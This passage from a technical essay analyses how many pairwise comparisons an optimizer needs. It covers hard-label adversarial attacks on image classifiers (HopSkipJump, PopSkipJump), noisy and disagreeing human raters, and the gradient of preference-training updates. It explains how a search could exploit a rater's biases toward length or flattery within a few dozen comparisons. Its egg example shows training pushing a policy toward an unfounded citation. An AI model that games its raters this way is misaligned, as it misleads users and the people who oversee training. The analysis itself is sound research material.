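Richtárik and Mahran's formula for a version of this routine gives 15,985 comparisons to get within one degree of the true direction in 1,000 coordinates. Averaging random directions, as HopSkipJump does, would take over 5 million. But averaging gets within 60 degrees after about 520 comparisons, whereas the signs and the tournament alone take 1,999. Averaging therefore suits attacks on images, which can make progress with very poor directions, but a search that has to end close to the best point needs the halving.

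### From directions to the lowest point

Zhang and Li used these directions in two methods. The first moves downhill in steps of preset length and needs on the order of dA comparisons. The second maintains a region that must contain a lowest point and uses each direction to cut part of it away. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it needs on the order of d² comparisons, whatever the accuracy. The best earlier bound for general convex functions was of order d⁴.

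Accelerated methods need only about √A steps with true gradients, while plain descent needs about A. Zhang and Li left open whether a search using only comparisons could achieve the same speed-up. The obstacle was that accelerated methods use the length of the gradient to set their step lengths, and comparisons cannot reveal that length.

In November 2026, Richtárik and Mahran showed that a search can do without that length. Each round of their method has four steps:

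1. Estimate the gradient's direction at the current point, and add it to a running total of all the directions so far.
2. Search along the downhill line from the current point for the lowest value of f.
3. Search for a still lower value on a plane through the starting point. The plane contains the point from step 2 and runs parallel to the running total.
4. Compare the results and keep the better point.

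The searches in steps 2 and 3 use comparisons to find how far to move. On the line, comparing two neighbouring points shows which side is lower, so the search can keep halving the segment. On the plane, the search encloses the lowest point in an ellipse, then shrinks the ellipse with a series of cuts, each based on a two-dimensional direction estimate.

The plane search makes the method fast. Let Δ be the remaining gap and G the length of the gradient. By convexity, G is at least Δ divided by the distance to a lowest point, or roughly Δ/R. The line search lowers f by at least G²/(2L), so plain descent is guaranteed to lower f by about Δ²/(2LR²) per round and needs about A rounds.

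At the lowest point of the plane, the gradient is at right angles to the running total. Each round therefore adds a unit-length direction at right angles to the sum of the earlier ones. By Pythagoras, the total after K rounds has length √K, whereas without the right angles it could be as long as K. Richtárik and Mahran derive from this that the average of Δ/G over the K rounds is at most R/√K. The gradient is then typically at least √K times longer than the minimum guaranteed under plain descent, and the gain per round is K times larger. After K rounds, the gap is at most 2LR²/K².

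When the directions and searches are exact, 15 rounds are enough for A = 100. The version that uses only comparisons runs for 100 rounds because its proof must allow for small errors in every step. At about the same time, an automated research system called Long Tails found a different comparison method with almost the same bound.

### Bits, scores and gradients

Richtárik and Mahran's method uses at most a constant times √A × [d log(2dA) + log²(2A)] comparisons, which is of order d√A without the logarithms. They also proved that, when A is at least 32, every comparison method needs at least

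(d/8192) × min(d, √A)

comparisons in the worst case, where min picks the smaller of the two numbers. For A between 32 and d², both bounds grow as d√A, so no method can improve on theirs by more than constants and logarithms. Above d², Zhang and Li's cutting method is the better choice, and it is near-optimal there.

The lower bound comes from a result about searches that see the exact value of f at any point they choose. *Lower Bounds For Gradient-Free Convex Optimization And Convex-Concave Saddle-Point Problems* (Dorn, Dvinskikh and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a search also needs on the order of d√A values in the same range, even with randomness and unlimited computation. Two exact values settle any comparison, so a method that needed far fewer comparisons could solve the problem with fewer exact values than this bound allows.

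The following table gives the case of d = 1,000 and A = 100, with constants and logarithms left out.

| What each query returns | Growth | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient | √A | 10 |
| The exact value of f | d√A | 10,000 |
| One comparison (Richtárik and Mahran) | d√A | 10,000 |
| One comparison (Zhang and Li, walking downhill) | dA | 100,000 |
| One comparison (Zhang and Li, cutting) | d² | 1,000,000 |

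Most of the queries in the table are needed because a gradient consists of d numbers and an exact value is only one. In this example, a search with exact values could estimate the gradient from 2,000 of them, two for each coordinate, instead of one query for the gradient itself. Using comparisons multiplies the 2,000 by about 12, since Richtárik and Mahran's settings require 23,977 comparisons for each direction. A comparison gives only one bit, but repeated halving recovers a number as precisely as the search needs within a couple of dozen comparisons.

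The attacks on distilled classifiers suggested that hiding a judge's scores does very little to protect it, and in this setting a proof shows this for a class of functions.

The 10,000 in the table helps show how the number of comparisons grows, but it is a poor forecast of the total. With its constants restored, Richtárik and Mahran's method uses about 2.4 million comparisons on directions alone, and its searches add more. The lower bound above comes to just over one comparison in this case. Dorn and colleagues also proved a simpler bound of 5d/16 values, which implies at least 157 comparisons. The true requirement could lie anywhere between 157 and the method's total. The theory does establish that, within this range, doubling d doubles the number of comparisons needed, and so does asking for four times the accuracy.

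### Preferences with no underlying score

A rater may have no score in mind. Scheinberg and Xiong (2026), in *Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles*, work from preferences without assuming a score. They assume that the rater can compare any two points, with ties allowed, and that the preferences are transitive, meaning that a rater who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z.

They also apply the convexity condition to the preferences instead of the function. If two points are each at least as good as x, then every blend of the two must be too. This condition is weaker than requiring the function to be convex. For example, log(1 + distance from the centre) is not convex, but it meets the condition because it ranks points exactly as the distance does, and the distance is convex.

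Without values of f, Scheinberg and Xiong measure progress by the distance between a best point and the nearest point that ties with the current one. Starting at a distance D, and given a further condition on how the sets of tied points curve, their method takes on the order of d × D²/ε² comparisons to reduce this measure to ε, where d is the number of coordinates. For 1,000 coordinates and a target of one tenth of the starting distance, that is on the order of 100,000 comparisons.

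If a smooth score exists, a point that ties with one at distance ε from the best has a gap of at most Lε²/2. That corresponds to A = 2D²/ε², so the bound has the same order as Zhang and Li's dA. Giving up the score therefore loses the acceleration. Scheinberg and Xiong proved that this loss is unavoidable for methods that move only along combinations of their estimated directions. In return, one version of their method doesn't require the value of D in advance, whereas Richtárik and Mahran's requires L, R and ε, which nobody could supply for a human rater.

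A search can therefore work without a hidden score, but it still requires consistent preferences. Even the weaker form of convexity is a doubtful assumption for writing, because someone who would be happy with either a formal apology or a joking one may well dislike a mixture of the two.

### Functions with many valleys

Without convexity, a search can settle in a valley that isn't the deepest. Finding the lowest point of such a function is NP-hard in the worst case, so nobody knows an efficient general method and most experts doubt one exists. Researchers therefore aim for a stationary point, where the gradient is almost zero. This point may be the bottom of a shallow valley or a pass between two valleys.

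Zhang and Li's method finds a point where the gradient has length ε or less using on the order of d/ε² comparisons. The method in *Finding Stationary Points by Comparisons* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also estimates the function's curvature, and needs on the order of d²/ε^1.5. This count grows more slowly as ε shrinks, but faster as d grows. With d = 1,000 coordinates, the second method needs fewer comparisons only when ε is below about one millionth, ignoring constants. Because comparisons don't reveal the gradient's length, both methods guarantee that one of the points they visit is stationary but can't identify which one.

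The direction routine doesn't use convexity, so a search on a non-convex function can still move downhill from wherever it starts, but it is no longer guaranteed to end near the best point. That may matter little to someone trying to exploit a rater, since an answer only has to beat its competitors.

### Choices that cannot be blended

The smooth theory also requires very small steps. With d = 1,000 and A = 100, Richtárik and Mahran's settings make the direction routine compare points about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ R apart, and an error-free rater would have to see which is better. If R were the distance from the Earth to the Sun, the points would be a quarter of a millimetre apart. Richtárik and Mahran warn that ordinary computer arithmetic may fail at the precision their searches require. Two written answers cannot be this close, and a real reader could not tell them apart if they were.

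A theory of separate choices fits text better. Suppose a writer may add any combination of 20 optional passages to an answer, as long as the total stays under 300 words. This allows up to 1,048,576 combinations. If their scores were unrelated, finding the best would take one comparison fewer than the number of permitted combinations, because every other combination has to lose at least once.

In *Combinatorial Optimization using Comparison Oracles*, Cohen-Addad, d'Orsi and colleagues (2025) assume that each item adds a fixed hidden amount, positive or negative, to a combination's total. They prove that on the order of n² comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors, are enough to find the best allowed combination of n items, whatever rule determines which combinations are allowed. For 20 passages, n² is 400.

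The search needs fewer comparisons because it can infer the results of some from others. If a joke improves one answer, it improves every other answer that has room for it, so the search doesn't need to test it again. The method draws a random sample of the allowed combinations and sorts it using comparisons. It then discards every combination that this order implies is worse than the best one in the sample. On average, this removes at least half of the remaining combinations, and the method repeats until few are left.

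Fixed amounts are a strong assumption, since a joke that improves a dry answer may ruin one that already has three jokes. When items interact, a result from one answer may not hold for another, and the n² bound does not apply.

The bound also counts only the questions put to the rater, not the computation needed to decide which combinations to discard. For some rules, the best combination is hard to find even when all the hidden amounts are known. Cohen-Addad and colleagues noted that the running time may be exponential, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which conjectured that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, cannot be solved in less than exponential time. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the hypothesis, so that argument no longer holds. Whether fast algorithms exist for such problems remains open.

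In practice, little has changed. OpenAI refuted the same hypothesis with an algorithm of its own, but Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that this algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. For some familiar problems, such as finding the shortest route through a network, Cohen-Addad and colleagues give methods that need few comparisons and also run quickly.

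Counting questions separately from computation matters in preference training because raters' time is scarce, while developers can buy more computing power. A search that does extensive computation between questions could get a lot of information from a few hundred answers.

### Pairs fixed in advance

All these methods use earlier answers to choose each pair, which can greatly reduce the number of comparisons they need. For example, one problem that Cohen-Addad and colleagues study is how to cut a network in two so that the severed links have the smallest total weight. A method that has to fix all its pairs beforehand needs exponentially many comparisons for this problem in the worst case.

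The loss is milder for smooth functions. A search that compares small steps in random directions cannot use halving, but it can still average. It would need almost as few comparisons as before to find a rough direction, but many more to find a precise one, as the figures of 520 and 5 million comparisons show.

Preference training is partly adaptive, because earlier comparisons influence later pairs only through the updated model that writes the answers. Developers can expect to find rough directions with a reasonable number of comparisons, but should not expect the d√A bound to describe how many they will need.

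### Worst cases and ordinary ones

Such a lower bound means that some function in the class is hard to search. The functions behind people's preferences may be much easier. *A one-bit, comparison-based gradient estimator* (Cai, McKenzie and colleagues, 2022) treats the case in which most slopes are close to zero. Its estimator draws on compressed sensing, a technique for reconstructing a signal from few measurements when most of its components are negligible, and it did better than earlier estimators on such gradients. If only 20 of 1,000 coordinates mattered and it was known which, d would fall from 1,000 to 20 and d√A from 10,000 to 200.

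Real training must depend on some such advantage. For a model with a billion parameters, the simpler of Dorn and colleagues' bounds implies that getting near the best setting takes at least 156 million comparisons in the worst case. InstructGPT's developers had at most 1.2 million, and raters still preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time. The developers started from a model that could already write and only wanted to improve it, which is much easier than getting near the best setting.

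For a function of 150,528 variables, the number of colour values in a typical photograph, the simpler bound implies that a search needs at least 23,520 comparisons to get near the lowest point. DPAttack needed a median of only 39 queries because it began with a good guess and only had to find a small change that altered the label. Similarly, a search could start to exploit a rater after a few dozen comparisons, even if fully optimising for that rater's preferences would take millions.

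## What rater error, hesitation and disagreement add to the cost

Raters contradict themselves and one another, and the number of comparisons a search needs depends on why they do it. A rater who sometimes misreads the question or clicks the wrong button errs at much the same rate on every pair, which usually multiplies the number of comparisons by a modest factor. A rater who can barely tell two answers apart is close to guessing, but may be reliable when the answers differ more. This kind of hesitation can multiply the number of comparisons by thousands. Raters can also be sure of their choices and still want different things, in which case it may be impossible to find the direction that is best on average, however many comparisons the search gets.

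### Errors at a steady rate

A bounded-error comparison is correct with at least a fixed probability above one half, however close the two options are. In the simplest case, the rater gives the wrong answer with probability e on every pair.

Averaging random directions, as HopSkipJump does, still works with such a rater. Each correct answer adds to the useful part of the estimate and each wrong answer subtracts from it, so the average gain per query falls to (1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e of its error-free value. The sideways part of the estimate is already random, so it grows with the square root of the number of queries whether or not there are errors. To reach the same accuracy, the search needs 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many queries. The query formula derived by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues contains this factor.

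The last column below applies it to the earlier example of getting within 60 degrees of the gradient in 1,000 coordinates.

| Wrong answers | Factor | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | about 520 |
| 5% | 1.2 | about 650 |
| 10% | 1.6 | about 820 |
| 25% | 4 | about 2,100 |
| 40% | 25 | about 13,000 |
| 45% | 100 | about 52,000 |

Another remedy is to repeat each question and take the majority answer, but this wastes answers if a rough direction is enough. If the rater is wrong 25% of the time, it takes 19 answers per question to bring the majority's error rate below 1%. A search that tries a new direction with every question needs only four times as many answers as it would with an error-free rater.

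The precise methods based on repeated halving need each question to be asked several times, because one wrong answer can send the search into the wrong half. If 25% of answers are wrong, asking each question 91 times in Richtárik and Mahran's routine for 1,000 coordinates keeps the chance of any wrong majority answer below 5%. This multiplies the total number of answers needed by 91, but the total still grows with the number of coordinates almost as slowly as when each question is asked once.

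### Attacks on classifiers that answer at random

To test how errors affect HopSkipJump, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues replaced a random share of a digit classifier's answers with wrong labels. They compared HopSkipJump with their own attack, PopSkipJump, and with a version of HopSkipJump that makes every query three times. The table gives the median size of the change to the image, where smaller is better.

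| Answers changed | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump, best of three | PopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| 5% | 0.022 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| 10% | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.006 |

Changing one answer in 20 made HopSkipJump's result almost four times worse, although the averaging step needs only 23% more queries at that error rate. The binary search that finds the boundary is more sensitive to errors. It takes about 15 queries on an image of this size, so a 5% error rate gives a 54% chance of at least one wrong answer. An early mistake can leave the search far from the boundary, where the labels don't depend on the direction and the estimate is mostly noise.

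To avoid relying on any single answer, PopSkipJump models the probability of the original label as an S-shaped curve along the line between the two images, and estimates the curve's midpoint, steepness and background error rate. It places each query where the answer should reveal the most about the curve, and stops searching once another query would save less than one query in the direction estimate that follows. It then calculates how many random directions it needs to match the accuracy HopSkipJump would have if every answer were correct. At error rates of 5% and 10%, PopSkipJump used a little over a third more queries than HopSkipJump. At the highest noise levels in the study, an attack could take a million queries.

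Some developers add randomness to a classifier to confuse attackers. They may switch off random parts of the network, add noise to each image, or crop and resize it at random. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested all three defences and found they added almost no robustness. PopSkipJump's final changes to the images were about as small as those HopSkipJump needed on the undefended networks. Like distillation, these defences left the decision boundary close to the original images.

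Later tests show that how well a defence works depends heavily on the attack. *BlackboxBench* (2023) ran targeted attacks on ImageNet classifiers, with some defences applied in training and others when the classifier was in use. RayS and another random search succeeded more than 70% of the time against every defence, while Sign-OPT often failed completely. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) proposes a newer randomized defence against attacks that use scores. Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by the same positive number doesn't change which is highest, so scaling of that kind would not affect a hard-label attack.

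### Hesitation between similar options

A constant error rate poorly describes someone choosing between two nearly identical answers. In a smooth model of comparison such as Bradley–Terry, the rater's reliability falls towards a coin flip as the options get closer. When the gap g between two hidden scores is small, a Bradley–Terry rater picks the better answer with probability of about 1/2 + g/4. Moving the observed win rate two standard errors away from an even split then takes about 16/g² comparisons, which is roughly 65 for a gap of 0.5 and 6,400 for a gap of 0.05. A search that is closing in on the best answer compares ever closer options, so it needs more and more comparisons to tell them apart.

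Jamieson and colleagues covered steady errors and hesitation with a single condition. The chance of a correct answer must be at least

1/2 + μ × gap^(κ−1),

up to some cap. Here μ sets how quickly reliability improves, and κ sets the type of error. With κ = 1 the gap drops out, which gives a fixed error rate. With κ = 2, the rater's advantage over guessing is proportional to the gap, as it is for a Bradley–Terry rater and a small gap. They proved lower bounds for strongly convex functions, which curve upwards at some minimum rate in every direction. After T queries in d dimensions, no method can guarantee an average distance from the lowest value smaller than the following, ignoring constants:

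| What each query returns | Smallest error any method can guarantee |
|---|---|
| A comparison with a fixed error rate (κ = 1) | exp(−T/d) |
| A comparison by a hesitant rater (κ = 2) | √(d/T) |
| The score itself, with random noise | √(d/T) |

With hesitant raters, reducing the error to a tenth therefore takes a hundred times as many comparisons. With noisy gradients, it would take only ten times as many queries, because the error falls as 1/T.

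Comparisons and noisy scores have the same bound because they are closely related. A rater who forms a noisy impression of each answer's score and picks the higher one produces a comparison with κ = 2. Psychologists call this the Thurstone model. Jamieson and colleagues also designed a method that adjusts one coordinate at a time using only comparisons, and its error falls as fast in T as the bound allows. However, its guaranteed limit on the error is d times larger than the bound, so their results don't settle how fast the error must grow with the number of dimensions.

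### The gradient that hesitant raters reveal

In *First-Order Information from Noisy Comparison Oracles* (November 2026), Chen, Scheinberg and Xiong worked out that cost for a related task, estimating the gradient at one point. They start from the probability that a rater prefers the current point x to a nearby point y. This probability is one half when y equals x and changes smoothly as y moves away. They call its gradient at y = x the comparison gradient, G.

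For smooth comparisons, G equals γ times the gradient of f, where f is the hidden score with its sign reversed. The number γ measures how quickly raters become reliable as the difference in score between two points grows from zero, and it is 1/4 for the usual form of the Bradley–Terry model. After a short move of length h in the best direction, the new point beats the old one with probability about 1/2 + h‖G‖, where ‖G‖ is the length of G.

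Comparisons can't determine γ and f separately. If every score doubled and raters became half as sensitive to gaps, the raters would still give each answer with the same probability. Chen, Scheinberg and Xiong therefore argue that a search should aim at G, which depends only on the raters' answers.

To estimate G, they use much the same averaging as HopSkipJump, but multiply each answer by d/(2h) to get the length right. Reaching an error of ε takes on the order of d²/ε⁴ comparisons if the gradient of f changes smoothly, or d²/ε³ if its curvature does too. They prove lower bounds of the same order, which apply even if the exact relation between reliability and the gap is known. Doubling the number of dimensions therefore quadruples the number of comparisons, and halving the error multiplies it by 16, or by 8 for the smoother functions.

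The exponents come from a trade-off in choosing the step length h. After T answers, the random error in the estimate is about d/(2h√T), so longer steps reduce it. But measuring the slope over a longer step, instead of at the point itself, adds a bias proportional to h. Keeping both errors below ε therefore requires h of order ε and T of order d²/ε⁴. If the curvature also changes smoothly, the biases on opposite sides of the point largely cancel. The remaining bias grows as h², so h can be of order √ε, which reduces T to order d²/ε³.

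For raters who never err, or who err at a steady rate, the corresponding figure is of order d log(d/ε). The two figures can't be compared directly, because they count the comparisons needed to estimate different quantities. Reliable comparisons give only the gradient's direction, and ε measures the error in that direction. Hesitant raters' answers also give a length, and the error in G is measured in win probability per unit of distance.

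To compare like with like, we can ask what a rough direction costs in each case. If w is the lead over 50% that the best step of length h would have, then the reasoning behind the error-free formula gives, for hesitant raters,

n ≈ d²/(4w²) × C² / (1 − C²),

where C is the cosine of the angle to the true gradient. Suppose there are 1,000 coordinates and the best step would win 60% of the time, so w = 0.1. Getting within 60 degrees then takes about 8.3 million comparisons, against 520 with an error-free rater. The reason is that a random step in 1,000 dimensions typically goes only about 3% of its length along the gradient, so the better of the two options wins just 50.3% of the time.

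Chen, Scheinberg and Xiong showed that a whole search using their estimator reaches a point where the length of G is at most ε after, on average, on the order of d²/ε⁶ comparisons, or d²/ε⁵ for smoother functions. At such a point, no short move has much more than an even chance of winning.

### Why larger differences are cheaper to learn from

Doubling the step length doubles w in the formula above, so the search needs only a quarter as many comparisons. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used this effect in PopSkipJump. When HopSkipJump estimates a direction, its test steps are 1/d times the distance between the current image and the original. PopSkipJump's are √d/100 times that distance, which makes them about 1,700 times longer on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. The longer steps made no significant difference to the results on classifiers without noise.

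Steps can't grow indefinitely because the hidden score curves. A long step can pass over a peak and end up lower on the far side, so the rater prefers the starting point even though a shorter step would have improved the score. The rater's reliability also levels off. A rater who already picks the better answer 99% of the time can barely show that another answer is better still. Chen, Scheinberg and Xiong's limit on the bias has a term for each effect, and the term for levelling off grows with the cube of the gradient's length.

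A bigger difference between two written answers usually means that they differ in several ways at once. The rater's choice is then more reliable, but it is harder to tell which difference caused it.

### Raters who want different things

Suppose two raters answer equally often, and a developer can make a model's answers more or less cautious. The table shows how much each rater gains from one more unit of caution in two imaginary situations. The numbers come from a proof by Chen, Scheinberg and Xiong.

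| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation A | −3 | +1 | −1 |
| Situation B | −1 | +3 | +1 |

On average, the raters would be better off with less caution in situation A and with more in situation B. But if they never err, Rater 1 always votes for less caution and Rater 2 always votes for more, in both situations. Because the votes are identical, the developer can't tell the situations apart, however many comparisons they collect. Any rule for guessing the better direction will be wrong at least half the time in one of them. A fixed error rate doesn't help, because it affects the votes equally in both situations.

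Hesitation helps, because people who care more about a difference are surer of their choice. The next table shows how Bradley–Terry raters would vote. The last column gives the number of comparisons needed to put the result two standard errors from an even split.

| Difference in caution between the two answers | Votes for less caution, situation A | Votes for less caution, situation B | Comparisons needed |
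|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 47.5% | about 1,600 |
| 1 | 61.1% | 38.9% | about 80 |
| 5 | 50.3% | 49.7% | about 89,000 |

With a difference of 1, Rater 1 is almost certain in situation A but Rater 2 wavers, so the less cautious option wins more votes. With a difference of 5, both are almost certain and their votes nearly cancel out. When differences are large, a single rater's preferences can be learned from fewer comparisons, but the votes may not show how strongly each rater feels.

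Chen, Scheinberg and Xiong proved that for a mixed group, G is the average of the raters' individual comparison gradients. Comparing options that differ only slightly therefore reveals the direction that is best on average, even if nobody records who gave which answer. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) is more cautious about mixed groups, because real preference data combines answers from unidentified people who may each have made only one comparison, so nobody can work out each person's scores separately.

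The result for mixed groups avoids this problem but requires every rater to have the same γ, meaning they are equally sensitive to small differences. If Rater 2 in situation A were more than three times as sensitive as Rater 1, the votes on small differences would wrongly favour more caution. The votes alone don't show whether a wavering rater cares little about the difference or reads carelessly.

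### How consistent raters of model answers are

A win rate of 70% can also reflect either disagreement between raters or hesitation within each rater. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) treats it as a split in the population, with each label a random draw. In the extreme case, 70% of people would always prefer the first answer and 30% would always prefer the second. But the same win rate could come from people who all waver and each pick the first answer 70% of the time. Two different raters would agree 58% of the time in both cases. A single rater asked twice would always make the same choice in the first case, but would do so only 58% of the time in the second. To distinguish hesitation from disagreement, a developer has to ask the same person again, and few datasets include such repeats.

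*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of whether raters repeat their own choices. Participants compared answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to personal memories and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first rated the answer "much better" and 59% when they had rated it "slightly better". A switch to "about the same" counted as a change, so outright reversals may have been rarer than these figures suggest.

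These agreement rates give the factor 1/(1 − 2e)². If a rater departs from their usual choice with probability e, independently each time, two answers to the same pair agree with probability A = (1 − e)² + e², so the factor equals 1/(2A − 1). Agreement of 68% corresponds to an error rate of 20% and a factor of 2.8. The factor is about 2 for pairs first judged "much better" and about 6 for those judged "slightly better". Hesitation would produce such a difference, but with only 46 and 29 pairs in the two groups, it could also be due to chance.

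Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a larger contrast in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*. They asked 20 graduate students to compare answers to 50 questions, and gave each pair to two students in opposite orders. The two verdicts were inconsistent for 14.5% of pairs when the answers came from models of very different ability, and for 33.2% when all the answers came from one model. The harder comparisons also took longer, at 10.4 minutes on average instead of 7.3. If all the inconsistency were independent error, estimating a direction from the similar pairs would take about three times as much rater time as estimating it from the dissimilar ones. Preference training often uses similar pairs like these.

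Feng and colleagues also counted how many verdicts would have to change before the students' judgments formed a consistent ranking. Each question had 30 verdicts, from 15 pairs judged in both orders. On average, 2.2 of these had to change for the varied answers and 6.5 for the similar ones. Most of the changes came from pairs whose two verdicts disagreed, since each such pair needs at least one change. Cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, explain at most about 1.5 changes per question for the similar answers and almost none for the varied ones. This is mildly encouraging for search methods that assume consistent rankings.

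Agreement between raters varies a lot with the task and with how researchers count ties. *TaP* (2025) reports agreement of nearly 80% on 300 pairs of answers. In *SocialArena* (2026), three annotators chose among four labels and all agreed on 39% of samples, so two picked at random would agree about 57% of the time. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two people comparing research ideas gave the same verdict only 44% of the time, but they picked opposite winners only 10% of the time. In the remaining cases, nearly half of the total, one person saw a tie and the other saw a winner, which looks more like hesitation than conflict. Two AI judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, gave the same verdict 82% of the time, so a search against AI judges may face much less noise than a search against people.

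Raters often disagree about answers to ordinary chatbot requests. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. After setting aside cases in which everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference, they found that raters disagreed about the winner on 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. In samples of these pairs that they studied by hand, answer length played a part in about 40% of the disagreements, unclear requests in about 20%, and errors in the answers in 14% for one dataset and 24% for the other. Most of the disagreement therefore came from differences in taste or in how people understood the request. More votes on such a pair measure the split more precisely but don't produce a better answer for everyone. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models favour one answer in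 these pairs almost as strongly as when raters agree.

Published datasets can make raters look more consistent than they are. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement, is 0 at chance level and 1 when raters agree perfectly. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports that kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the dataset's developers kept only the three closest ratings of up to five and ran further quality checks. Using all the ratings, Zhang and colleagues measured 0.389 for preferences derived from this dataset. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.890 for the successor dataset, but its developers also kept the three closest judgments and dropped pairs on which even those differed widely. Better-qualified raters probably contributed to the increase too. Filtering gives a reward model cleaner data but doesn't remove disagreement among the people who later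 use the model.

### Errors that lean one way

The errors considered so far are random and average out over many comparisons. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many rater errors are not like this. They studied two datasets in which people gave ratings from 0 to 100 instead of comparing answers, so their figures don't carry over directly to comparisons. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In a dataset about harmful requests, when raters saw two prompts with the same meaning but different wording, their two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases.

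The more consistent half of the raters also gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the other half, and leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that averaging won't remove the problem. The scale may explain part of this difference, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers also accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, and that nobody has yet shown whether filtering out inconsistent raters leads to better models.

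Developers can sometimes turn a one-sided error into a random one. If raters tend to favour the answer they read first, showing the answers in random order cancels this bias on average. Wang, Zeng and colleagues found very little order bias in their data, with an average preference of −0.003 on a scale from −3 to 3. Randomisation cannot remove a bias towards long or flattering answers, because length and flattery are part of the answer itself. Extra comparisons only help a search find such biases more precisely.

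## How preference training turns comparisons into updates

Preference training uses the probability that the policy assigns to each answer to turn raters' comparisons into changes to the policy's parameters. These probabilities change smoothly with the parameters, so a developer can compute which small parameter change makes a winning answer more likely.

### The simplest update

Suppose a developer draws two answers to the same prompt, y and y′, from the current policy and asks a rater which is better. Let o be 1 if the rater picks y and 0 if the rater picks y′. Write π(y) for the probability of answer y, and ∇log π(y) for the gradient of its logarithm with respect to the parameters, which is the direction that increases this probability fastest. The developer then moves the parameters a short way along

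(o − ½) × (∇log π(y) − ∇log π(y′)).

The first factor is +½ if y wins and −½ if it loses, so the step makes the winner more likely relative to the loser. In *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) analyse this update together with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. They show that Online IPO, an existing training method, takes the same steps apart from a constant factor and a cap on their size.

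The average of many such steps has a simple meaning. Suppose the developer keeps a frozen copy of the current policy, and let W be the win rate of the policy in training against that copy. A small change in the parameters affects how often the policy gives each answer, but not which answers raters prefer. The gradient of W is therefore the average of p × ∇log π(y), where p is the probability that a rater prefers y to y′. The update has two parts, and each of them averages to this gradient:

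- The part with ∇log π(y) averages (p − ½) × ∇log π(y). The probabilities of all answers add up to 1, so ∇log π(y) on its own averages to zero and the ½ drops out, leaving the gradient of W.
- The part with ∇log π(y′) averages −(p − ½) × ∇log π(y′). Both answers come from the same policy, so we can swap their names, which turns p into 1 − p. The expression becomes (p − ½) × ∇log π(y) and again averages to the gradient of W.

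The average step is therefore exactly twice the gradient of the win rate against a frozen copy of the model. Yu (2026) proves the corresponding result for larger groups of answers, with every pair compared, in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*. Neither result assumes the Bradley–Terry model, or even that answers have a hidden score.

HopSkipJump also averages directions weighted by the labels it receives, but its directions are random, and its average is exact only in the limit of tiny steps at the decision boundary. In preference training, the directions come from the gradients of the two responses, and the average is exact however much the responses differ. The average also has the right length, because a win rate is a probability and therefore has a defined scale.

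The win rate is a natural target for this kind of data. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, proved that, apart from variants that rescale the preference probabilities, it is the only measure of a model that respects both the raters' choices and how often the model gives each answer. But the frozen copy that serves as the model's opponent has to change after every step. Tiapkin and colleagues found that this may make training unstable, and they stabilized it by also keeping the policy close to an earlier version of itself.

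### One update in numbers

Suppose the policy gives only three answers to the question about boiling an egg, and its parameters are three numbers called logits, one for each answer. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The difference ∇log π(y) − ∇log π(y′) is then +1 for y, −1 for y′ and 0 for the third answer, so each comparison raises the winner's logit by half a step and lowers the loser's by the same amount.

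With the hidden scores used earlier, the answer that cites food scientists beats the one about cold water 62% of the time and the plain answer 75% of the time. The cold-water answer beats the plain one 65% of the time. Suppose the policy draws the plain answer and the food-scientist answer, and the rater picks the latter. With a step size of 0.05, the winner's logit rises by 0.025 and the loser's falls by 0.025. The probability of the food-scientist answer rises from 10% to 10.4%, and the probability of the plain answer falls from 60% to 59.2%.

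The next table gives the averages. The last column assumes 100 comparisons of answers from the starting policy.

| Answer | Probability before | Win rate against the policy | Average change in logit per comparison, in steps | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Six minutes, which food scientists have found to be ideal." | 10% | 68.7% | +0.037 | 13.5% |
| "Six minutes from a full boil, then straight into cold water." | 30% | 57.5% | +0.045 | 42.1% |
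| "About six minutes." | 60% | 43.1% | −0.082 | 44.4% |

The first +0.037 comes from two kinds of pair. The policy draws the food-scientist answer with the cold-water answer 6% of the time and with the plain answer 12% of the time. Together, these pairs contribute 0.06 × 0.12 + 0.12 × 0.25, or about 0.037. The new policy beats the old one 52.6% of the time.

At first the cold-water answer gains more, because the policy gives it three times as often and so it appears in more comparisons, but it won't stay ahead. Yu proved that, for a single choice with errors of this kind, a policy is stable only if all its answers have the highest score. Here, a stable policy must always cite the food scientists, whether or not they found anything.

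Because comparisons don't record the size of a difference, the update can also favour an option that is worse on average. In one of Yu's examples, the update moves towards an option that scores 1 in 90% of cases and −20 in the rest, and away from one that always scores 0.

### What the trainer knows that an attacker doesn't

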